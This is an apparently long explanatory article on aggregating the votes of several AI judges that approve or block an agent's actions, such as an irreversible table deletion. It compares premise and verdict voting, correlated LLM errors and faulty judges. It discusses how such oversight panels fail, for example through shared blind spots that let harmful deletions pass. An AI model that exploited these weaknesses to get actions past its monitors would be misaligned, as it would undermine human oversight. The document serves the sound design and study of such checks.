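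The team could break the tie by giving some questions more weight. If a change of verdict counts double, approval has a total of 6 and the two tied blocking sets have 5 each, so the panel blocks. If a change on either premise counts double instead, approval has 6 and those blocking sets have 7 each, so the panel approves. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing between voting on verdicts and voting on reasons, though a team can at least set them openly and in advance.

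Larger panels often avoid the tie. For an all-must-pass checklist with equal weights, when majorities accept every criterion but reject the action, the panel overturns whichever of those majorities has the smallest margin. In the five-judge example, every criterion passed 4–1, a margin of three, and the judges opposed the change 5–0, a margin of five. The panel therefore overturns one criterion and blocks the change, as all its members wanted. The verdict isn't arbitrary, but the stated reason is, because all five criteria have the same margin and any of them could be the one overturned.

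More complicated voting rules take more computation. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, warns that combining judgments is computationally demanding in general. Twenty independent premises allow more than a million consistent sets of answers, and comparing them all soon becomes impractical as premises are added. Distance-based rules, like premise voting and fixed orders, also do not settle every question by a separate vote. Dietrich and List show that any rule of this kind lets some judge gain by misreporting in some case.

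### Leaving some questions open

The panel can treat all judges equally and all questions equally if it may leave some questions unanswered. Let m be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set of claims on the agenda. If each judge is consistent and the panel accepts a claim only when more than (m − 1)/m of the judges support it, the accepted claims will always be consistent. To see why, suppose the panel accepted every claim in a minimally inconsistent set, which has at most m claims. Fewer than 1/m of the judges rejected each claim, so the judges who rejected at least one claim can't make up the whole panel. At least one judge must then have accepted every claim in the set, which a consistent judge can't do.

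For the database panel m is 3, so each claim needs more than two-thirds support. Judges A, B and C give exactly two-thirds to p, to q and to blocking, so the panel avoids the contradiction by taking no position on any of them. The threshold rises with the number of criteria, because k criteria together with "block" make an inconsistent set of k + 1 claims. With ten criteria, the panel needs at least twelve judges before it can overrule a single dissenter.

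Larger panels can still accept the reasons for running a change without accepting that it should run. Suppose six of ten judges accept both p and q, two accept only p, and two accept only q. Each premise has 80% support, so the panel accepts both, but approval has only 60% and fails. The team could let the panel draw the conclusion anyway, but then approval would need less direct support than the premises, so the team would no longer be treating the questions alike. The theorems in Mongin's review show that unanimity is the only rule under which the panel accepts everything that follows from its accepted claims, treats judges and questions alike, and respects unanimous answers.

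The panel can leave a question open if a person can then decide it. List and Pettit describe a related arrangement in which one member may decide, but only when the group's votes conflict. For an AI panel, that member could be a human reviewer. The judges then no longer count equally, and the reviewer has to be available whenever a conflict arises. Software that must act at once needs a default, and if that default is to block the action, the vetoes return.

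### Judges who line up

Majority voting would be enough if the troublesome combinations of opinions never came up. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified one pattern that rules them out, *unidimensional alignment*. Judges are aligned in this way if they can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of judges, the middle judge is then always in the majority, so the panel's answers match that judge's and are consistent if that judge's are. List also proved that, for opinions of this kind, majority voting is the only method that treats all judges equally, treats all questions equally, and gives consistent answers to every question that isn't tied.

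Judges A, B and C can't form such a line. Only C rejects p, only B rejects q, and only A approves, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. If C rejected both premises, the order A, B, C would work. The panel would then adopt B's opinion, that the user authorised the deletion but nobody can undo it.

Alignment is enough to make majority voting consistent, but so is a weaker condition in List's review. It requires every minimally inconsistent set of claims to contain two that no judge accepts together. The two-premise conflict needs all three of the opinions that Judges A, B and C hold. If any one is missing, the weaker condition is met and majority voting is consistent, however large the panel is.

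Judges who differ only in strictness will line up, since a strict judge accepts a subset of what a lenient one accepts. Specialists in security, privacy and backups probably won't. Some political theorists have suggested that discussion may bring a panel's opinions closer to a line, but a team can't know in advance that it will. Selecting judges because they line up would be unwise, since it removes the variety that makes several judges worth having.

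Scores have a condition similar to alignment. Dietrich and List show that medians stay consistent if, for any two judges, one gives values at least as high as the other's on every quantity. A panel whose members differed only in their general pessimism would meet this condition. The panel in the risk example did not meet it, because Judge A gave the lowest probability and the highest loss, and no judge was in the middle on every quantity.

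## Which method is right more often?

A consistent panel can still approve deleting the wrong table. Each request has a right verdict, because the user either authorised the deletion or didn't, and a working backup either exists or doesn't. Under the simplest assumptions, premise-level voting usually reaches the right verdict more often. Verdict-level voting does better when most requests are bad, when the judges are few and not very accurate, or when allowing a bad action does far more harm than stopping a good one.

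### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 Condorcet showed that a majority vote on a single yes/no question is right more often than any one judge, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. This result assumes that the number of judges is odd, that each is right with the same probability, above one half, and that their errors are independent.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With eleven such judges, the figure is 98.8%. The majority is wrong only when most of the judges err on the same case, which rarely happens when their errors are independent. If each judge is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. For example, three judges who are each right 40% of the time form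 a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, used the theorem to compare the two methods of voting. A shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, gives the formulas and uses the example of a university department voting on tenure for a colleague who must be good at both teaching and research. It notes that the theorem still holds if judges differ in accuracy, provided their average is above one half, and if they share some influences, provided these aren't too strong. AI judges may not meet the second condition, because *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that their errors overlap heavily.

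### Three judges who are right 80% of the time

Suppose each of the three database judges is right about each of p and q 80% of the time, and all six answers are independent and honest. Under premise voting, the theorem applies to each premise separately, so the panel is right about each one 89.6% of the time.

Under verdict voting, the theorem applies to the judges' verdicts, whose accuracy depends on the case. A judge approves a good action only when right about both premises, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If only one premise holds, a judge approves by mistake when right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which happens 16% of the time. If neither holds, a judge approves only when wrong about both, which happens 4% of the time.

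| What is true | Right verdict | One judge is right | Premise voting is right | Verdict voting is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises hold | approve | 64% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one holds | block | 84% | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither holds | block | 96% | 98.9% | 99.5% |

In the first row, premise voting is right when the majority is right about both premises, which has probability 0.896 × 0.896, or 80.3%. Verdict voting is right when at least two of the three judges approve. Each approves with probability 0.64, so the probability is 0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36, or 70.5%. In the second row, premise voting wrongly approves when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has probability 0.896 × 0.104, or 9.3%.

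Under a conjunctive rule, premise voting necessarily approves more good actions and more bad ones than verdict voting. It is about 9.8 percentage points more accurate on good actions, but 2.5 points less accurate on actions that fail one test and 0.6 points less accurate on those that fail both. Premise voting is therefore right more often overall unless bad actions are much more common than good ones. If half of all requests pass each test, independently, premise voting is right 90.1% of the time and verdict voting 89.1%. If only 30% pass each test, verdict voting is right 94.2% of the time and premise voting 93.8%. The two methods are equally accurate when about 38% of requests pass each test, which means only about one request in seven is good.

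Bovens and Rabinowicz plotted this dividing line for panels of different sizes. Premise voting is more reliable over most of the range, but verdict voting compares better as the panel shrinks, the judges get less accurate, and good cases become rarer.

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, scored each method by the share of bad actions a panel approves and the share of good actions it blocks, so the scores don't depend on how common good actions are. They proved that when the two shares get equal weight, premise voting beats verdict voting for any odd number of judges and any accuracy above one half. They also tested an intermediate rule of their own, which approves an action if the judges who accept both premises, p and q, outnumber those who reject p and also outnumber those who reject q. With three or five judges, this rule always agrees with verdict voting, and in larger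 panels it is sometimes more lenient. When the two shares get unequal weights, any of the three rules can be the best.

### More judges can make the verdict vote worse

If each judge is right about each premise more than half the time, the jury theorem implies that premise voting becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Verdict voting needs more accurate judges to recognise a good action, because each judge has to be right about both premises at once. List proved that if accuracy on each premise is below the square root of one half, about 70.7%, the chance that a verdict vote gets a good action wrong approaches 100% as the panel grows.

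The table gives the chance that a panel approves a good action.

| Number of judges | Premise voting, judges 60% accurate | Verdict voting, judges 60% accurate | Premise voting, judges 80% accurate | Verdict voting, judges 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| 11 | 57% | 17% | 98% | 83% |
| 101 | 96% | under 1% | over 99% | over 99% |

When judges are 60% accurate, increasing the panel from three to eleven almost halves the chance that a verdict vote approves a good action. A panel of 101 blocks nearly everything, though its record may still look respectable. If half of all requests pass each test, the panel is right 75% of the time, the same as if it blocked every request.

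Both methods end up blocking bad actions as the panel grows, and verdict voting gets there faster. The results are reversed for a disjunctive rule. Suppose a monitoring panel should sound an alarm when it sees either of two warning signs. If neither is present, a judge who is 60% accurate on each sign correctly reports "nothing wrong" only 36% of the time. A large panel that votes on the verdict will then almost always sound a false alarm, while one that votes on each sign will almost always stay quiet.

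Miyashita extended the comparison to other decision rules in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*. Under Condorcet's assumptions, premise voting tends towards the truth in large panels, while verdict voting does so only if a further condition holds.

### What the theorem assumes about the judges

Dietrich and List proved a jury theorem (Theorem 4) that covers scores as well as yes/no answers, for panels that take the median estimate of each quantity. Their opening example is a contest, reported by the statistician Francis Galton in 1907, in which about 800 visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

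A judge counts as competent on a quantity if its chance of overestimating the quantity and its chance of underestimating it are each below one half, so a competent judge may rarely give the exact value. The theorem is that if judges are independent, equally reliable and competent on every quantity, the median becomes more likely to be correct as the panel grows, with a probability that approaches one. The chance that the panel's answers contradict one another then approaches zero, because the true values are consistent.

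The median of a set of yes/no answers is the majority answer, so the theorem applies to majority votes. It is consistent with the 70.7% threshold because "competent on every quantity" includes the verdict. Judges who are 60% accurate on each premise are competent on p and on q, but not on the verdict when the action is good, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Dietrich and List call the assumptions "very unrealistic". Unequal reliability is the easiest to deal with, because the median still approaches certainty if judges are competent on average. The other two are harder. Judges often rely on the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading. If the agent's log records a backup that doesn't exist, each judge is probably more likely than not to get q wrong, and adding judges makes the error more certain.

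Their weaker Theorem 5 allows for such cases. It requires only that judges tend to be competent, meaning that any accuracy above one half is at least as likely as the accuracy equally far below it. Larger panels are still more accurate on average, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100% because the evidence sometimes misleads everyone. Dietrich and List suggest taking medians only for the premises and calculating the rest from those, so that judges need to be competent only on the premises.

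### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In the original three-judge example, if the user did authorise the deletion but nobody can undo it, Judge B, who accepted only p, is right about both premises. Judge A, who accepted both, is wrong about q. Judge C, who accepted only q, is wrong about both but still votes to block. The verdict vote correctly blocks the deletion 2–1, but this result relies on Judge C's two errors cancelling out. Under the premise vote, both p and q pass, so the table is deleted.

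Verdict voting's advantage on bad actions comes from cases like this one, so Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish reaching the right verdict for any reason from reaching it for the right reasons. Premise voting meets the second standard when the panel is right about both premises, and verdict voting meets it when a majority of judges are each right about both. In the 80% example, premise voting reaches the right verdict for the right reasons 80.3% of the time and verdict voting 70.5%, whichever premises are true. When only one premise holds, premise voting correctly blocks the action in 90.7% of cases, but 10.4 percentage points of that come from panels that misjudged at least one premise. Verdict voting correctly blocks it in 93.1% of cases, but 22.7 points of that come from panels without a majority of judges who got both premises right.

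By this standard, premise voting never does worse than verdict voting. If most judges are right about both premises, then most are right about p and most are right about q, so the premise vote gets both right. List makes the same argument from the vote counts, without assuming anything about probabilities.

Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, thought Bovens and Rabinowicz's comparison was unfair because it counted every case where no complete set of answers had majority support as a failure for verdict voting. Such cases are common. Hartmann and Sprenger replaced verdict voting with a rule that adopts the complete set of answers shared by the most judges, so it always gives a full answer. Premise voting was still right more often, and they proved that it also outperforms every other procedure that meets some reasonable constraints.

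Whether the reasons matter depends on what happens after the decision. Hartmann and Sprenger imagine a city council that turns down a new harbour because it expects no profit, and later learns that the harbour would have been profitable but would have ruined a marine reserve. The council made the right decision, and its mistaken reason did no harm. But a job applicant rejected for a bad reason can contest the decision, even if there was also a good one. A blocked agent is more like the applicant. If the panel reports that authorisation is missing when the real problem is the backup, the user will confirm the authorisation and send the request again.

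Bovens and Rabinowicz offer a defence of verdict voting based on some philosophers' view that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable method produced it. On that view, verdict voting also gives the group more knowledge in cases where it is right more often than voting on reasons.

### Giving the verdict some weight

A panel can also combine premise voting and verdict voting. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, studied a family of distance-based rules in which a change to the panel's verdict counts t times as much as a change to a premise. For an all-must-pass rule, the panel adds t times the margin of votes for approval to the margin for each premise, and approves only if every total is above zero. Setting t to 0 gives premise voting, and a very large t gives verdict voting.

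In their example, three of seven councillors accept both premises, two accept only the first and two only the second. Each premise wins 5–2, a margin of 3, while approval loses 3–4, a margin of −1. The council therefore approves for any t below 3.

In a large panel, the accuracy that judges need for a good action to pass rises with t, the weight of the verdict relative to each premise. It is 50% for premise voting, about 61.8% when the verdict has the same weight as a premise, and 70.7% for verdict voting. A large panel of reasonably accurate judges can give the verdict some weight without losing accuracy. If judges are 70% accurate, the average margin per judge on a good action is 0.40 for each premise and −0.02 for approval, so the panel wouldn't block the action until t reached 20.

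Small panels of weak judges are the exception. In simulations with judges who were 56% accurate, Hartmann and colleagues found that premise voting approved too often, because in a small group a majority for a premise can easily arise by chance. They still recommend giving the verdict a low weight in general. Even when they treated wrong approvals as worse than wrong blocks, premise voting did best with eleven judges who were 70% accurate and a 70% chance that each premise held.

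The scoring in that test, however, penalized a wrong approval at most twice as heavily as a wrong block. In the same set-up, verdict voting overtakes premise voting once the penalty for a wrong approval is about 7.5 times the penalty for a wrong block. Wrongly approving an irreversible deletion could easily be more than 7.5 times as bad as wrongly blocking one.

### Choosing by cost

In the 80% example, which method is right more often depends on the mix of good and bad actions. Premise voting makes 9.8 fewer wrong blocks than verdict voting per 100 good actions. However, it makes 2.5 more wrong approvals per 100 bad actions that fail one test, and 0.6 more per 100 that fail both. These differences are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1.

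If every bad action fails exactly one test, verdict voting does less harm overall when a wrong approval is more than 4G times as harmful as a wrong block, where G is the number of good actions per bad one. If every bad action fails both tests, the threshold rises to 16G, because both methods catch nearly all of these actions and verdict voting's extra caution prevents fewer wrong approvals.

| Share of requests that are bad | Break-even cost ratio, bad actions fail one test | Break-even cost ratio, bad actions fail both |
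|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 20% | 16 | 64 |
| 10% | 36 | 144 |
| 1% | 396 | 1,584 |

If a needless block costs $20 of a reviewer's time and a wrongful deletion costs $10,000, the cost ratio is 500, and verdict voting is better when more than about 0.8% of requests are bad in one respect. If the agent is only renaming a column and a mistake takes an hour to fix, premise voting is better unless bad requests are common.

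The 4 comes from the judges' accuracy. With three judges, the methods conflict only when each premise has passed 2–1. One "yes" and the "no" cancel out, which leaves one "yes" for each premise, and a judge who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to be right as wrong. The number is 9 for judges who are 90% accurate and 1.5 for judges who are 60% accurate, so a team that doubts its judges should lean towards verdict voting. Adding judges favours voting on reasons. With eleven judges at 80% accuracy, verdict voting is better only if the ratio exceeds about 18 times the number of good actions per bad one. Adding criteria also favours voting on reasons, but less strongly. With three judges and five criteria, the number rises from 4 to about 7.

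A team can also work out the odds for a single split vote. Suppose each premise holds for half of all requests, and judges who are 80% accurate vote 2–1 in favor of each of two premises. Each premise is then 80% likely to be true, so the action is good with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Approving is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is less than 64/36, or about 1.8, times as bad as a wrong block. This kind of calculation requires knowing the judges' accuracy and how often each premise holds. Hartmann and colleagues used it as a benchmark for the voting rules, and premise voting came very close to it in their typical case. They also found that if a team has to guess the judges' accuracy, guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

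The same arithmetic shows that verdict voting can treat equally strong evidence differently. Suppose two judges accept both premises and the third rejects both. Each premise again passes 2–1, so if all the answers are independent, the evidence is exactly as strong as in the original example. But the verdict vote now approves the action 2–1, whereas it blocked the action in the original example. A team that finds two 2–1 votes too weak to justify a deletion should block in both cases. It can do this by approving only if at most one of the six answers is "no". That rule approves 65.5% of good actions, compared with 70.5% for verdict voting, and blocks 94.4% of actions that fail one test, compared with 93.1%. In this three-judge model, whenever verdict voting has a lower expected loss than premise voting, this rule has a lower expected loss than either.

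## What changes when the judges make the same mistakes?

The accuracy figures for premise and verdict voting apply to judges who err independently, which AI judges don't. When their errors overlap, both methods get worse at recognising good actions, and the difference between the two methods shrinks.

### Why AI judges share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing judges with more accurate ones may therefore also make their errors more alike.

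Nobody has established the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found even stronger overlap among three models' forecasting errors, suggests that the models learned from much the same internet text, that developers fine-tune them in similar ways, and that they share a basic architecture. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

Judges on a panel may also make the same mistakes because they all get the same prompt. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* with five small open models, each judging under two styles of prompt. On their main dataset, two judges with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than two with different styles. Rewording the instructions therefore looks like a weak remedy, and what the instructions leave out may matter more than how they are worded.

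Premise voting relies on judges erring independently on each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the 84 most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that outputs probabilities rather than text, with three language models' verdicts on the same criteria. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, whereas about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" are debatable, because the human raters had often disagreed too. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the raters knew, in which case a clearer criterion would help more than another judge.

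### How many votes is a panel worth?

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a panel whose errors overlap. To calculate it, score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let r be the average correlation between two judges' scores. For n judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's score has variance v, the average of n independent scores has variance v/n. A correlation of r between each pair of judges multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the panel is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. That number is n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. If r is above zero, it can never exceed 1/r, however many judges the team adds.

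*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

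| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Accuracy predicted for independent judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |

The panel did 8 to 22 percentage points worse than it would have if its judges had made errors independently. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors. Two standard methods of weighting judges by their estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when one method had access to correct labels. The first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's effective votes.

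Ambiguous items can't be the whole explanation for the judges' shared mistakes. Many of the items are ambiguous, and a judge can be "wrong" on them just by reading a sentence differently from most people. But on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

Newer models still often make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The three averaged 92% accuracy on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Adding the other frontier models and five weaker open ones raised that number to 3.8 but lowered majority accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a harder benchmark, the mixed panel was more accurate.

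A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project to label product data, used 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 effective votes, and the panel outperformed each of its members. A panel's effective vote count can also rise while its decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed the correct labels on items where one group of judges already leaned the wrong way. The correlation between votes fell, so the panel appeared to rise from 3.4 effective votes to 6.0, but its majority decisions became less reliable. A team should therefore measure the panel's accuracy as well as the correlation between its votes.

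### Why a jury of problem-solvers does better

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reached a much more favourable result by having the jurors solve each problem alone instead of grading solutions. Liu then used the panel's most common answer to select from twelve candidate solutions written by one model. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method selected a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer among the twelve. No selection method could have beaten 56.7%, because the remaining problems had no correct candidate.

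Agreement was also a sign that the panel could be trusted. Four models all gave the same answer on 85% of a broader set of 500 mathematics problems, and they were right on 99.5% of those. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time.

The jurors' errors were no more independent than the judges'. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, above the 0.39 among the nine judges on MNLI. But a mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, so two models can fail on the same problem and still disagree, and the correct answer can still get the most votes.

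That protection disappears when models share a misconception. If every model gives the same wrong answer to a question, no measure of agreement can detect the error, so Liu calls the share of such questions the *shared-error floor*. It was zero on the competition problems, 3% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

A yes/no question such as "Did the user authorise this?" has only one wrong answer, so any two judges who get it wrong also agree. For three judges who are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4, Liu's formula gives a 6.8% chance that all three are wrong, compared with 0.8% for independent judges. A panel that votes on yes/no premises is thus much closer to the nine judges than to the jury, and the jury's success on mathematics is little reason to trust such a panel.

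Disagreement is still informative in both settings. The nine judges were right on 90.9% of the MNLI items where they were unanimous and 63.1% of the others. Liu also concedes that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability, which fits the last column of the table above. But a team needs trusted labels to identify that member.

### What overlap does to the choice of method

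To model shared errors, suppose the three database judges give identical answers on both premises with probability c and otherwise judge independently. Each judge is still right about each premise 80% of the time.

When the three judges are identical, the panel decides as a single judge would, so both methods approve a good action 64% of the time. When the judges are independent, premise voting has an advantage of 9.8 percentage points on good actions. If the judges are identical with probability c and independent otherwise, the overall advantage is 9.8 × (1 − c) points.

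In this model, c is also the correlation between two judges' errors on a premise, so measured correlations can serve as values for c. Those measurements come from other tasks, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| c | Where a correlation of this size was found | Premise voting approves a good action | Verdict voting approves a good action | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
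| 0 | independent judges | 80.3% | 70.5% | 9.8 |
| 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues, ten open-model judges | 76.9% | 69.1% | 7.8 |
| 0.39 | *Nine Judges*, MNLI | 73.9% | 67.9% | 6.0 |
| 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues, three frontier judges | 71.2% | 66.8% | 4.3 |
| 1 | copies of one judge | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0 |

At c = 0.56, premise voting loses 9 points to overlap, about twice what the team would lose by switching to verdict voting. Finding a judge that makes different mistakes, without being much less accurate, could help more than choosing the better voting method. Adding judges also helps less than it does when their errors are independent. At c = 0.39, even an enormous panel voting on premises approves only 86% of good actions, because in 39% of cases it still behaves like a single judge.

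Verdict voting's advantage on bad actions shrinks by the same factor, 1 − c, so the break-even points are the same as in the independent case. If verdict voting was the better choice for an irreversible deletion in that case, it still is, but the choice matters less.

The advantage may shrink even faster. In the model, judges who copy each other on p also do so on q. If the copying instead happens separately on each premise, with probability c each time, the advantage becomes 9.8 × (1 − c)² points, because the two methods can conflict only when the judges split on both premises. At c = 0.39, that is 3.7 points.

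Overlap has a larger effect on how much the team can trust a unanimous answer. If half of all requests are authorised and three independent judges all answer yes to p, the probability that the user authorised the request is 98.5%. With c = 0.39, it falls to 88%. In this model, a 2–1 split can occur only when the judges aren't copying one another, so the odds calculated for independent judges still apply to it. The team should therefore discount unanimous votes but not 2–1 splits.

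### A blind spot on one premise

Suppose the judges assess p independently but make the same mistakes on q. They all read the agent's log, which always lists a backup, so they always conclude that the company can undo the deletion. Each judge's verdict then depends only on p, and both methods reduce to a majority vote on authorisation.

If the user did authorise the deletion but the backup doesn't exist, the panel approves it 89.6% of the time under either method. Without the blind spot, the rate is 9.3% for premise voting and 6.9% for verdict voting. Requiring unanimity on q doesn't change the 89.6% rate, since the judges are already unanimous.

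The flaw makes the panel approve more good requests, so a team that mostly sees such requests could mistake it for an improvement. When the backup does exist, the panel approves 89.6% of authorised deletions, up from 80.3% or 70.5%.

Recording the judges' votes on each premise can show where the panel goes wrong. If the team investigates ten bad deletions and finds that the panel was right about p every time and wrong about q every time, it knows to replace log reading with a direct query to the backup system. Records of verdicts alone would show ten wrong approvals but not which premise the panel got wrong. The team still has to investigate, because 3–0 votes on q look the same whether the judges are reliable or all making the same mistake. It can also keep these records even if the panel decides by counting only verdicts.

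Judges' reliability varies by type of premise. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models check single yes/no criteria against the work of AI agents. On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on planning criteria but 72.1% on tool-use criteria, where GPT-5.4 scored 89.7%. The scores give equal weight to missed passes and missed violations. An overall accuracy figure would not show this weakness, but a team could use the criterion-level scores to choose a different judge for each premise.

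### One faulty judge

A panel can also fail because one member is broken. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels that score several attributes of a response and average the results. Sometimes a judge's output is malformed and the software records zeros. This happened in 0.6% to 3.4% of cases on average, depending on the benchmark, and in 33% of cases for the smallest model on one benchmark. The paper proves that if nothing limits the scores a judge can return, a single faulty judge can pull the average arbitrarily far from the truth, however large the panel is.

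RoPoLL replaces the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' sets of scores. In one test, the experimenters corrupted 30% of the judgments by randomly setting each attribute's score to the top or bottom of its scale. The panel's typical error was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. With no corruption, using the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%.

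The geometric median protects against a faulty minority, so it offers little protection against shared mistakes. If two out of three judges are wrong in the same way, the geometric median will be wrong in that way too.

A yes/no vote already limits a broken judge to one vote, but that vote can do considerable damage. Suppose one of the three database judges always answers no. Under either method, the panel then approves an action only if both other judges accept both premises, so it approves only 41% of good actions. If the broken judge always answers yes, the panel approves an action with one false premise 35% of the time under premise voting and 29% under verdict voting.

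Acharya and colleagues compare their method with a median taken separately for each attribute, which for yes/no answers is the same as a premise vote. But they don't use a decision rule to turn the attributes into a verdict, and the geometric median wouldn't remove the conflict if they did. If yes is 1 and no is 0, and each judge has coordinates for p, q and approval, then judges A, B and C are at (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These points are equally far apart, so their geometric median is their average, (⅔, ⅔, ⅓). When these coordinates are rounded, the panel accepts p and q but blocks the change.

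### Modelling the overlap

Another approach is to estimate how the judges' votes depend on one another and correct for it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this with a model from physics. Each judge has a term for how much it tends to vote yes, and each pair of judges has a term for how much they tend to vote yes together. If the pair terms are the same whether the right answer is yes or no, the best rule is a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If the pair terms differ, which judges agree is also evidence about the right answer. For example, two judges might both vote yes mainly when a misleading phrase has triggered them.

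With six judges and no correct labels for training, the fuller model was right on 90% of items in a test of relevance, compared with 80% for simple majority voting. The scores were 79% and 69% in a test of toxicity, and 68% and 60% in a test of summaries. *Nine Judges* had concluded that no weighting scheme could recover the missing votes, but the methods it tested mostly treated judges as independent, and a rule that uses patterns of agreement does more than reweight votes. The gains may not generalize, however. Hossain and colleagues tried two simpler corrections for overlap on eight sets of factual claims, and neither beat simple majority voting.

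Balasubramanian and colleagues model one yes/no label per item, so they haven't tested the method premise by premise either. A team could fit separate models to p and q, then apply the company's policy to the two estimates. That would correct for mistakes that judges share on a premise, but not for any link between a judge's errors on p and on q. To account for both, the team would need a joint model covering all four true/false combinations of p and q, and enough past cases to estimate it.

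## Do judges' verdicts follow from their own reasons?

Judges can make the same mistakes and still reason consistently from them. The theory assumes that each judge's verdict follows from the decision rule and that judge's own answers, so a judge who accepts p and rejects q must block. But if the software asks each judge about p, q and the verdict separately, the verdict may contradict the other two answers.

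When it doesn't fit, voting on verdicts and voting on reasons can conflict without any doctrinal paradox.

| | p | q | Verdict the policy implies | Verdict the judge gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| Judge B | yes | yes | approve | block |
| Judge C | yes | yes | approve | block |
| Panel | yes (3–0) | yes (3–0) | approve (3–0) | block (2–1) |

All three judges accept both p and q, so the same majority supports each premise and the paradox's usual cause is absent. The conflict arises because Judges B and C block a change that they agree passes both of the policy's tests. The panel's outcomes are still yes to p, yes to q and block, as in the original example, so a team that keeps only the outcomes can't tell the two cases apart.

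A team that keeps each judge's answers can also apply the policy to each judge's answers separately and count the resulting verdicts. If this count gives a different result from the premise vote, the panel has a doctrinal paradox. If it gives a different result from the vote on stated verdicts, at least one judge's verdict doesn't follow from that judge's reasons.

Inconsistent judges can also make the verdict vote more lenient than the premise vote. Under the company's rule, any action that consistent judges approve by a verdict vote would also pass a premise vote. But suppose two judges think nobody can undo the deletion and approve it anyway because the table looks like junk. The verdict vote now approves the deletion, and the premise vote blocks it. Whenever this happens under an all-must-pass rule, at least one judge has departed from the policy.

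The accuracy comparison also changes, because it assumed that judges derive their verdicts from p and q. A judge who answers the verdict question directly might be right more or less often. If three independent judges are each right about 71.5% of the time on good actions when asked directly, their verdict vote matches the 80.3% that premise voting achieved with judges who were 80% accurate on each premise. A team would have to measure how accurate its judges are when asked directly, since their accuracy on p and q no longer determines this.

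### People who report facts and people who apply a rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether applying a rule to people's factual answers gives the same result as asking people whether something breaks the rule. They wrote four fictional codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. An item complied only if it had none of the three, so the rule is conjunctive for approval, like the database policy.

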